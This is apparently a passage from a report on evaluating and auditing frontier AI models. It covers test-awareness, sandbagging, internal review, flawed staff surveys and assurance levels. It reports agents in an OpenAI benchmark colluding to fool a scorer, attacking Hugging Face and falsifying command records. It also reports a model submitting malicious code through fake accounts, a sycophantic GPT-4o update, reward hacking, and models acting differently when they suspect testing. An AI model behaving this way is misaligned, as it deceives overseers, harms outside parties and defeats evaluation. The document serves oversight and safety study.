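The obvious remedy is a test that a model can't tell from real work. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) advises developers to make tool responses and data realistic, because inconsistencies can reveal that the model is being tested. Real incidents are a good source of such tests. OpenAI paused internal deployment of a model that had misbehaved on long tasks, then turned the failures into evaluations. It found that improving the model's results on them also made the model behave more safely in production. This is unusually direct evidence that a test predicts real behaviour, although a test built from past failures will miss new kinds of failure.

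OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes a way to produce realistic test material in large quantities. The company takes conversations from a recent deployment, removes identifying details, and has the new model continue them from a fixed starting point. The mix of topics matches real use, and the model responds to messages real people wrote. Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, reports that OpenAI found "far lower" rates of evaluation awareness in tests based on production data than in its usual pre-release tests.

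The method is weaker for agents, because someone also has to simulate the tools and files the agent would use. The conversations also come from users of the previous model, who may ask a more capable one for different things. User conversations are private, and OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally cannot get this evidence. It has studied public chat data as a possible substitute.

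It is also hard to tell whether a test is realistic enough. A low rate of remarks about testing is not sufficient, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Such remarks also do not always come from a flaw in the test. In the discussion of *Predicting LLM safety before release*, one participant points out that models also raise the possibility of a test in real use, for instance when a tool returns an error. A company should therefore compare the rate of such remarks in its tests with the rate in deployment. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues more generally that any measure of evaluation awareness needs deployment data to validate it. Before release, that data can come only from earlier models or a limited pilot.

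### Suppressing awareness inside the model

Researchers can use white-box methods to estimate how awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour, without waiting for deployment. They look for a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes testing from ordinary conversation, suppress that pattern, and run the same behavioural test again. If misbehaviour increases, the original result was probably too favourable.

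*Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic system card on an experiment that suppressed a pattern called "Testing vs. Conversation" in a model. The model then mentioned testing less often, and its misaligned behaviour increased moderately. It misbehaved more often than unaltered versions of Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 but less often than Sonnet 4.5. As a control, Anthropic also suppressed random patterns, which had much smaller effects, so the increase did not come simply from disturbing the model.

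Longterm Wiki reports that in an earlier experiment on Sonnet 4.5, suppressing the model's awareness of being tested reduced the share of cases in which it mentioned testing from about 80% to between 0 and 40%. Misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1 and 9%. The unaltered model's perfect score was therefore partly due to its awareness of the test, though the rate after suppression was still fairly low. That rate may be an underestimate, because the model still mentioned testing in up to 40% of cases, so suppression had not fully removed its awareness.

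### Deliberate underperformance and METR's checklist for GPT-5

A model might also fail a capability test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The company would then leave out safeguards that its own threshold requires, and more attempts or better prompts would not reveal the capability if the model failed every time.

Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR evaluated the model and used AI to review its reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not strategically underperforming, and it also caught many cases of cheating. But a model's reasoning is useful evidence only if the developer hasn't trained the model to make that reasoning look innocent, and an outside tester can't tell this from transcripts. METR therefore also asked OpenAI to answer an "assurance checklist", and the answers made it more confident that the measured capabilities and monitoring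 results were not misleading.

The checklist was an early attempt to combine an outsider's test with facts that only the developer knows. It takes little effort and records the developer's answers, but a wrong answer could go unnoticed unless the evaluator can also inspect the evidence behind it. METR itself expected that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work. GPT-6 Astra illustrates the difficulty, because a model that can solve a 40-minute mathematics problem without writing anything down could also decide to fail an easier task without leaving a trace in its written reasoning.

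### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. About 1,200 agents worked together to cheat, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on another company. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on the same day in August as OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

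Some of the tasks were impossible, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed during the incident. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but those that were stuck began leaving messages for one another. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files and divided the work, and some risked failing their own task to collect information for the group.

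Many agents had already obtained the right code illegitimately. Some had read that the scorer would also check how an agent had obtained the code, so the group set out to fool the scorer. They turned to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to try to learn how the scorer worked. On 11 July the agents got into the company's systems, where they ran programs on dozens of servers and obtained some private data. Of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the group for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. They often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and a few agents refused to take part.

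OpenAI had missed several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent exchanging messages and noticed forbidden internet access. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, add that another team found related evidence on 27 June, after an automated security alert. On 5 July, the company opened a security incident because the agents' activity had caused an outage. It fixed part of the problem and restarted the tests, but the response leaders did not know about the message exchange or understand its significance. OpenAI did not connect its own agents to the attack until 20 July.

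OpenAI already had monitors that read agents' reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Like Anthropic with its contractor platforms, the company had protected the routes it considered risky and left out an internal one.

### What the investigation could establish

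The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries, far more than they could read, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol. That model had taken part in the attack, and METR describes the AI agents it relied on as often unreliable. The investigators could not query the unreleased model that, according to Jackson and Ford, had run 95% of the agents. They received the fuller data only on the last visit, and it greatly changed their understanding of what the group had been trying to do.

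OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. The investigators therefore did not examine the signs from May or the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The scope also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's remedies would work. On these points the public has only the company's account, which the investigators had not seen before publication and did not check.

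OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text. METR took no fee but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. It also admits that it made some drafting and editing decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. The report is still strong evidence for the main facts, because the investigators had the agents' messages and unredacted reasoning, and OpenAI's account agrees with theirs. It is much weaker evidence that nothing else happened. Jackson and Ford object that the company with the most at stake chose the investigators and decided what they saw.

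### A score may reflect cheating

The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the code, so an agent could have passed by submitting the code it had obtained illegitimately. OpenAI reports that the attack did not improve any scores, but a pass obtained this way would have looked exactly like evidence of hacking skill. OpenAI also found that cheating had earned a high reward during training, when an agent asked to recreate a software package found a way to copy the original and submitted the copy.

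Checking how a model got its answer requires a trustworthy record, and the agents had tampered with theirs. In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, agents had made it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. The cases METR found were small trials, but it can't rule out others that the agents hid better. A company should therefore keep a second record that the agent can't change and compare the two. The agents made little effort to disguise their written reasoning, so investigators could still use it.

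A model's own description of its work also needs checking. peralice found that the numbers Fable 5.2 reported using differed slightly from those in its code, and peralice at first mistook the grader's correct warnings for bugs. Testers can also give models less reason to cheat by removing impossible tasks or by offering an approved way to report that a task can't be done. OpenAI has begun to train its models to report this.

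### Testing can itself cause harm

OpenAI had reduced the safeguards for ExploitGym to find out what its models could do. It later built a test to measure how often a model attacks infrastructure during the same benchmark, and found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. The incident is therefore poor evidence of how often ChatGPT would behave this way, but the test did lead to a real intrusion at Hugging Face.

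The risk remains when an outside evaluator runs such tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking test in which AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the test that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

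AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes it made before resuming most of its work around the start of October. These included tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring of every evaluation. OpenAI now monitors the reasoning in every evaluation that gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff must pause the activity after a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

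Evaluation awareness makes these controls more important, because a model that suspects a test may wrongly treat real people as part of it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated AISI's test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning.

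Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer models did better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or evaluation awareness explains the improvement. One way to find out would be to repeat the simulation while suppressing the models' internal signs of awareness.

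## Reviewing the evidence inside the company before a decision

The people who run a test usually also write up the result, often for managers who want to release the model. A company can ask other employees to check that work before it decides whether to go ahead. These reviewers lack the independence of an outside auditor, but they can start before release and see everything the testers saw. They need to check more than the test results, because a company can make a bad decision even when the results are accurate.

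### Good results before a bad release

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

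The update combined several changes to training, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One rewarded the model according to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings users gave its answers. People often prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions, the small group who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of the in-house experts who talked to the model felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, although some of its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The company had to weigh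 the good test results against a few experts' unease, and it decided to launch, which it later called "the wrong call".

The A/B test was probably accurate, since users did like the new version. But OpenAI had just trained the model on users' approval, so a test that measured approval was likely to favour the update even if the model had got worse. A reviewer from outside the team might have asked what thumbs-up ratings don't measure.

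OpenAI's procedures also gave the experts' doubts little weight. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users, and the company used tests for deception and hallucination mainly to track progress. OpenAI has since promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. This all comes from OpenAI's own account, which is unflattering enough to be fairly believable.

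### Internal algorithmic auditing

Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, published a full procedure for internal review, which they call internal algorithmic auditing, in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020). The auditors are employees, so this is not an independent audit, but they work separately from the team that builds the product. The procedure has five stages, and the GPT-4o update helps illustrate what each might have found.

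In the scoping stage, the auditors write down what the product is for, which of the company's principles apply to it, and whom it could hurt. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy, so the auditors would have written it down before anyone saw a test result. They then map who is building the system and whom it will affect, partly by interviewing staff. Interviews might have led them to the researchers who were studying emotional reliance.

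Next, the auditors collect documents, using a checklist of what the engineers should have written about the model and its data. A missing document counts as a finding. The auditors then run their own tests and rank the risks by likelihood and severity. In the last stage, reflection, they compare the results with the expectations they wrote down at the start and agree on a plan for fixing the problems. They keep the whole record in a design history file, an idea borrowed from medical device makers.

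The order of the stages matters most. Auditors who start from the test results may see only that everything passed, but they will notice that no test covers sycophancy if they have already listed it as a concern. However, Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share some of their employer's interests and biases, and that careful auditing is slow compared with the usual pace of AI development. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. A company updating its models that often will want a shorter procedure for minor updates, but it must first decide which updates are minor. OpenAI expected the April update to be fairly subtle, and later concluded that there is no such thing as a "small" launch.

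### Effective challenge in banks

Banks have long experience of internal review, because they use statistical models to decide whom to lend to and to estimate how much they could lose. In 2011, American regulators issued guidance known as SR 11-7, which asked banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limits and get it changed.

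Effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence, according to the 2011 guidance. Reviewers have better incentives if they work separately from the developers and aren't paid more for approving models. They need enough technical knowledge to find flaws. They also need explicit authority and the support of senior management, or developers can ignore them. OpenAI's expert testers were competent enough to sense a problem in April 2025 but had too little influence to stop the launch.

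Regulators replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) says the new version is expected to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The new version is much less specific about the reviewers' position in the company and no longer deals in detail with separate reporting lines, pay or the authority to challenge developers, as the law firm Orrick explains in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). It also replaces detailed duties for the board and senior managers with general principles such as clear roles and accountability. Internal audit's comparatively limited role is to judge whether the bank's practices are "rigorous and effective".

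There is a reasonable case for the change. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the regulator of national banks, describes the new approach as risk-based, and having a separate review department does not guarantee honest criticism. But an AI company that wants to copy the banks should still start from the 2011 version, because the company's hardest questions will be who sets the reviewers' pay and who can overrule them, which only the older version covers in detail.

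The current guidance does not cover generative AI, even at banks. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) quotes the regulators' explanation that generative and agentic models are "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank that uses a chatbot must therefore decide for itself how much of the approach to apply, and an AI developer has no official version of it to follow.

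### Building review into the release process

Reviewers should report to a manager whose success does not depend on the launch. Anthropic separated the writers from the reviewers in a 2025 pilot, when it prepared its first full argument about the risk of sabotage by its own models. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the report, and two other employees, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, reviewed it. They agreed with the report's assessment of the risk but doubted parts of its argument and evidence. Anthropic also published their review.

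The reviewers also need the power to delay a release. A workable rule would require the lead reviewer's signature before a launch, and an executive who wanted to go ahead without it would have to send the board written reasons. This would not have guaranteed a better decision about GPT-4o, but someone would have had to explain why the users' approval outweighed the experts' doubts.

A company can also weaken a review team by reorganising it. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeats a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team. Outsiders can't easily tell which account is right, because a company can keep a team's name while changing who does the work and whom they report to. A board can protect its reviewers by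 requiring its own approval for any change to their reporting line, budget or leader.

Before testing starts, the testers should give the reviewers a written plan stating what result would change the company's conclusion. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) criticised the pilot for leaving this unclear, and asked Anthropic to identify which evidence would have changed its conclusion had it come out differently. For example, Anthropic had cited Claude Opus 4's weakness to jailbreaks as a sign that the model could not carry out very complex tasks. METR considered this barely any evidence, because a capable model can still be easy to trick. The flaw in this argument would have been obvious if Anthropic had first asked whether a model that resisted jailbreaks would have seemed more dangerous.

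The record should include every test the testers ran, including those they left out of the write-up. If they try eight versions of a benchmark and report only the three with the most reassuring results, all three scores may be correct, but a reviewer who reads only the write-up will not know about the other five. The record should also keep original answers alongside any later corrections, so that a reviewer can see what changed and why.

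The testers then write up their case as an argument that others can challenge step by step. Anthropic's pilot report considered nine ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe, from poisoning the training data of its successors to sabotaging decisions in major governments. It relied on three general claims about Opus 4: it was unreliable at highly complex tasks, it could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

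METR marked the evidence and the reasoning for each major claim separately, and recorded whether it agreed with the claim. For example, it mostly agreed that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks, but wanted to know how complex the tasks had to be, since a simple scheme may need no written reasoning. METR's draft review listed 17 minor and six significant problems. Anthropic revised its report, and the final review listed nine minor and three significant problems, some of them new. An internal team could mark its company's draft report the same way before any outsider sees it.

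Finally, reviewers need direct access to the board, so that an executive who disagrees with them cannot control what the directors hear. At Anthropic, a separate body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose some of the company's directors. In April 2026, Anthropic changed its policy to let the trust request outside reviews of the company's Risk Reports and approve the choice of reviewers. The company must also brief the trust regularly. But if the briefings come only from management, the trustees may not learn that an internal reviewer objected.

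### Dissent and confidential information

Reviewers and testers may keep quiet if they expect to lose their jobs for criticism. During the 2025 pilot, METR asked Anthropic whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the documents behind it. Other reviewers could usefully ask the same question, but a "no" is reassuring only if employees had a safe way to complain.

In October 2026, OpenAI and three of its former safety researchers disagreed publicly about the line between dissent and misconduct. The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed the three for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI says they violated its rules for handling such information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026).

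A week later, the researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, published an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, among others. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) summarises it, drawing on reports by TechCrunch and CNBC. The three denied mishandling sensitive information and warned that the way OpenAI had talked about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to work in ways that had been "an integral part of working at OpenAI" until the week before. OpenAI replied the next day that they had committed a "significant breach of trust". It said it had investigated before dismissing them, and that the decision was not about their raising safety concerns.

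The public does not know exactly what information the researchers shared or what permission they had, so it can't judge who is right. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling confidential information, including information that could help an attacker. The researchers' warning about their colleagues could be correct even if the dismissals were justified, because people who don't know what they may share will share less than the rules allow. Safety staff who work with outside evaluators have to share some information to do their jobs.

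A company can reduce this uncertainty by writing down in advance what staff may share with each evaluator and who can approve an exception. If it suspects a breach, someone other than the managers responsible for the disputed work should investigate and report to the board. Surveying staff anonymously every few months would also show whether they had become more reluctant to raise concerns. The questions need careful wording, as Anthropic found when it surveyed its staff about a model's abilities.

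### The survey of 16 employees

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. Most of the company's automated tests were saturated, so it relied mainly on a survey of only 16 employees.

Anthropic gave METR the survey questions and details of how it had handled the answers. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identifies the most important question as whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the tools and software around it. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

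That option made the survey nearly useless for showing that a risk was very low, because somebody who put the chance at one in a thousand had to tick the same box as somebody who put it at 45%. If all 16 employees had thought there was a 40% chance, Anthropic would still have received a unanimous "unlikely". METR suggested adding an option such as "<1% chance", or letting people write in any percentage.

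Five of the 16 initially chose a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The Risk Report then stated that no participant believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question as Anthropic meant it. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different", and METR found that Anthropic's summary had counted the missing answer as a negative one. An accurate summary would have said that 15 people put the chance below 50%, four of them after a follow-up, and that one had not directly answered.

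METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, although it saw only summaries of the conversations. But following up on only the worrying answers can bias a survey even if everyone is polite and honest. Suppose that four of 16 people believe that a model has reached the threshold, and that a quarter of each group misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. Three believers and three of the others then say yes. Following up with these six corrects the three who misread the question, but nobody contacts the believer who said no by mistake, so the final count is three instead of four. The company should follow up with everyone, or with a random sample of those who gave each answer.

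The wording also encouraged reassuring answers. The survey's title referred to ASL-4, a level in Anthropic's safety policy, and staff read in its introduction that the results would be a main input in deciding whether the model had reached that level. The table containing the key question covered abilities that "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this might lead people to understate what the model could do.

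Even a well-worded survey would have depended on whether staff could judge the model's effect on their work, and METR had reason to doubt that they could. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced software developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them 19% slower. In the Anthropic survey, staff also had to predict what the model could do with better tools, and some may not have used the model for long.

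METR also found a gap in the argument. Anthropic reasoned that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. But progress might speed up enormously without full automation if AI wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people still chose the research direction. Better survey questions would not have fixed this, because the company was trying to rule out full automation rather than a large speed-up.

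Despite all this, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It relied heavily on evidence from outside the Risk Report, including its own tests of Opus 4.6. By the time of the review, people had also been using the model for months, and nobody had credibly reported that it had automated a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report.

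Anthropic had stronger evidence than the survey. In correspondence with METR, it described examples of the model's mistakes, an analysis of how staff used the model, and results from its general capability index. METR considered this meaningful extra evidence that the risk was low, but not enough without outside evidence. A critical reader of the draft could have asked why the company relied on 16 survey answers when it had this material.

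### The August report and a factor of two

The next Risk Report, published in August 2026, covered models as they stood on 15 July. By then Anthropic had much more capable models, and its concern was how much AI was already speeding up its research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains the company's threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress, in more detail. The pace must have doubled, or be expected to double, from the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the work, and AI must be a plausible cause of the increase.

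In the public version of the report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, reports that the company admitted it was less confident of this than before. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

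In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold by July. Brinsa reports that METR used figures from the private report to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

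The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty. In a related assessment of Anthropic in October, METR's main analysis of the company's capability index put the acceleration at about 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. An estimate just below the threshold is therefore weak evidence that the true value is below it. "Not yet by a factor of 2" accurately describes the central estimate but leaves out that the true figure could easily be above 2.

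In October, METR judged from several kinds of evidence that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team was not unanimous, and it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave the polls little weight because a researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for a training run.

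METR also estimated, with considerable uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October. If the pace had exactly doubled, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times the old rate. The models would still meet the threshold as Cotra summarizes it, because the threshold is based on the total pace and requires only that AI be a plausible cause. A company that wanted to avoid crossing it could argue that only the AI-driven part should count. A rule written in advance should specify which part counts and what to do when the estimate is too close to the threshold to tell whether the models met it.

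Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, personally believes that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In its early November filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. That was more than three months after the July cutoff, so the change in wording may simply reflect better models. Readers can do little to check any of these judgements, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

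In both reviews, METR agreed that catastrophe was unlikely. In the spring it criticised Anthropic for relying on weak evidence. In November the evidence was much better, and they disagreed about how to describe a result close to the threshold. Both times, Anthropic's public summary was more definite than its internal information. News reports can remove still more of the uncertainty. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opens with the finding that Anthropic is working about twice as fast as a year ago, although METR's baseline was a 19-month period that ended in October 2025.

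### Which errors a colleague could have caught

The miscounted answer was the easiest error to find. A colleague with no expertise in AI could have found it in an afternoon using the 16 original answers and the follow-up notes. The missing answer option was also easy to spot, but a reviewer needed to see the survey before staff filled it in. After that, the company could only run the survey again or claim less from it.

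Reviewers need the underlying data to find a miscount. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they describe as relatively lightweight, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the August report. A reviewer in that position can test the reasoning but could not discover that "none of the participants" counted someone who had not answered. An employee can usually get the raw data more easily than an outsider.

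The flaw in Anthropic's reasoning about full automation was harder to find from inside the company. If everyone there has spent years treating full automation as the danger point, a colleague reviewing the reasoning may not question it. Companies can assign someone to argue the opposite case or choose a reviewer from a different field, but a person who has never worked there is more likely to notice an assumption that all the staff share.

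Anthropic had reviewed the February report internally and shared the review with METR. The inaccurate summary was still in the report when METR began its work in March. METR does not describe the review's contents, so the internal reviewers may have missed the problems or raised them without effect. A company that wants to know which happened should keep each reviewer's comments with the writers' responses.

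A company can also estimate how many problems its reviewers miss by having two people review the same draft separately and compare lists. Suppose one finds 12 problems, the other finds ten, and six are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's 12, so the second reviewer's ten are probably about half of the total, which suggests about 20 problems. The two reviewers found 16 between them, which leaves about four that neither saw. Colleagues tend to notice the same things, so the number missed is probably higher, and the estimate is more useful if one of the two comes from outside the company.

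An outside review may come too late to inform the release decision. METR started work on the February report on 6 March and delivered its finished reviews on 27 April, when Opus 4.6 was already in public use. METR also relied on evidence from that public use, which nobody had when Anthropic decided to release the model. Before a launch, the company's own staff may be the only people able to compare the survey's 16 answers with the sentence summarising them.

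## What internal evaluation shares with an audit and what only an audit adds

A colleague who checks a survey's 16 answers against the sentence summarising them is doing part of an auditor's job, and may do it as well as an auditor would. Internal staff can also do much of the rest. The table divides an audit into seven parts and compares what a company's own team and an outside auditor can contribute to each.

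| Part of the work | The company's own team | An outside auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Running tests | Can run every test, usually with more time and computing power | Can repeat a sample and add tests the company did not choose |
| Choosing criteria | Can write specific thresholds, but the company can change them | Can hold the company to a law, a standard or its own earlier promises |
| Access | Can reach the model's internals, training records and the people who built it | Sees what the contract or the law allows |
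| Completeness of evidence | Knows where to look, but outsiders can't tell what it left out | Can search for omissions and report a refusal to hand over records |
| Organisational controls | Can check whether engineers followed procedures | Can also check whether executives overrode them |
| Independence | Can work separately from the product team, under the same employer | Has no stake in the result, if its income and future access don't depend on it |
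| Public conclusion | Gives the company's view of itself | Gives the view of someone free to disagree with the company |

Running a test is the same job whoever does it. Two testers who give the same model the same intrusion tasks, with the same tools and number of attempts, should get about the same score even if only one of them works for the developer. Insiders usually have better access and can ask a colleague what an odd log entry means.

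Outsiders can take part in an evaluation without having much access or control. In 2025, Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for an international test of AI agents led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, and translated test data into Kiswahili. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no record that the Kenyan researchers ran the models themselves. Across twelve African evaluation projects, groups that designed a test but did not control its computing power, funding or model access never had more than partial independence. An outside group's name on a report is weak evidence that the group controlled the work.

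An internal team can write good criteria, and may be the only group that knows enough to make them specific. But it can't stop its employer from rewriting them when a model comes close to meeting them, as Anthropic did with its threshold for new weapons. Internal review of organisational controls has a similar limit. An employee can check whether engineers completed the release checklist, but will find it harder to investigate the executive who wrote the checklist and sets the employee's budget.

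An insider can't supply two things, independence and an independent public conclusion. An employee may be honest, sceptical and right, but readers can't tell that employee's approval from that of someone who gave in to pressure. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, argue that outsiders also bring a wider range of methods. A company can get some of that benefit by hiring people with different training, but they will still work for the company.

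### Four levels of assurance

Outside audits also differ greatly in how much the auditor takes on trust. Brundage and colleagues grade this with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, plus some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; obvious gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; any concealment |
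| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; partial access to model internals, samples of training logs, decision records and staff interviews | Carelessness; cherry-picked results; broken rules in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself or involves several parties |
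| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks, several separate audit teams and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has anticipated |

The biggest change comes between AAL-2 and AAL-3. At AAL-1 and AAL-2, an auditor looks mainly for mistakes and assumes the company is not trying to deceive anyone. From AAL-3 upwards, the auditor also looks for deception. AAL-4 is meant to satisfy even a rival government that expects cheating, for example if the United States and China agreed on limits for AI and each wanted proof that the other was complying.

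Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they considered only AAL-1 achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026 and thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 if serious investment began soon. They estimate, with what they call great uncertainty, that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. The US Chamber of Commerce's figure of "hundreds of thousands of dollars" would therefore pay for AAL-1, the lowest level of assurance.

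This scale grades what an outsider has verified, so ordinary internal evaluation is not on it. A company's staff may have as much access as an AAL-3 auditor, but their published conclusion gives the public less assurance than an AAL-1 audit because readers must trust the company for everything. An outsider who tests a model only through the public product also falls below AAL-1. Government and private testers who get several versions of a model before release, along with some internal documents, roughly meet the technical part of AAL-1.

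METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 report went deeper in places than its AAL-1 review of the sabotage report, but METR saw only summaries of some evidence, so it still took a good deal on trust. The on-site investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack came closer to AAL-2, but only on one narrow subject and for dates that OpenAI chose.

A thorough audit can also reach the wrong conclusion about a company by examining only part of it. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen. An auditor may test the best-known product but not a riskier internal model. The company may later change a filter or add a tool, so the audited system no longer matches the one in use. Parts that are safe separately may be dangerous together, for instance when a model that refuses harmful requests in a single chat becomes part of an agent that splits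 the work into harmless-looking steps. Or the public service may be secure while the servers that store the model are not, so a thief could run the model without its safeguards.

Insiders make these errors too. Anthropic, for example, overlooked its contractor platforms. An outside auditor who tested only the public product would also have missed them, so a wider scope would have helped more than independence alone.

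### Who should produce the facts

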